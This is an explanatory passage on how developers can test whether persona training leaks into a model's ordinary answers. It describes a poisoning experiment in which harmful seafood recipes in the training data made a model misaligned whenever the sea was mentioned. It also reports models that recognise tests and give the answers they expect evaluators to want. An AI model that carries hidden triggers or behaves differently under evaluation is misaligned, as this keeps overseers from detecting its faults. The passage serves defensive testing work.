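Developers can test for leakage directly by giving the policy ordinary prompts before and after persona training and comparing the answers. Counting is enough to detect a tic such as the goblins, while people or a classifier can look for changes in tone. For the simulated patient, the developer might check whether the model's shopping summaries have become gloomier.

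Some prompts should resemble the persona's usual setting. In an experiment that Qureshi describes, researchers mixed harmful seafood recipes with normal ones in the training data. The model became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea but otherwise behaved normally. A model trained as a patient might likewise write normal kettle reviews but respond to a sad user with sadness, so testing only kettle reviews would miss the fault.

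Tests can also fail because the model recognises them. Højmark and colleagues show transcripts, selected as striking examples, in which models treat a conflict between grader and user as a test and choose the answer they expect evaluators to want. Developers should therefore also examine samples from real use, with users' consent. OpenAI's first investigation began with complaints about overfamiliar conversation rather than a failed evaluation.
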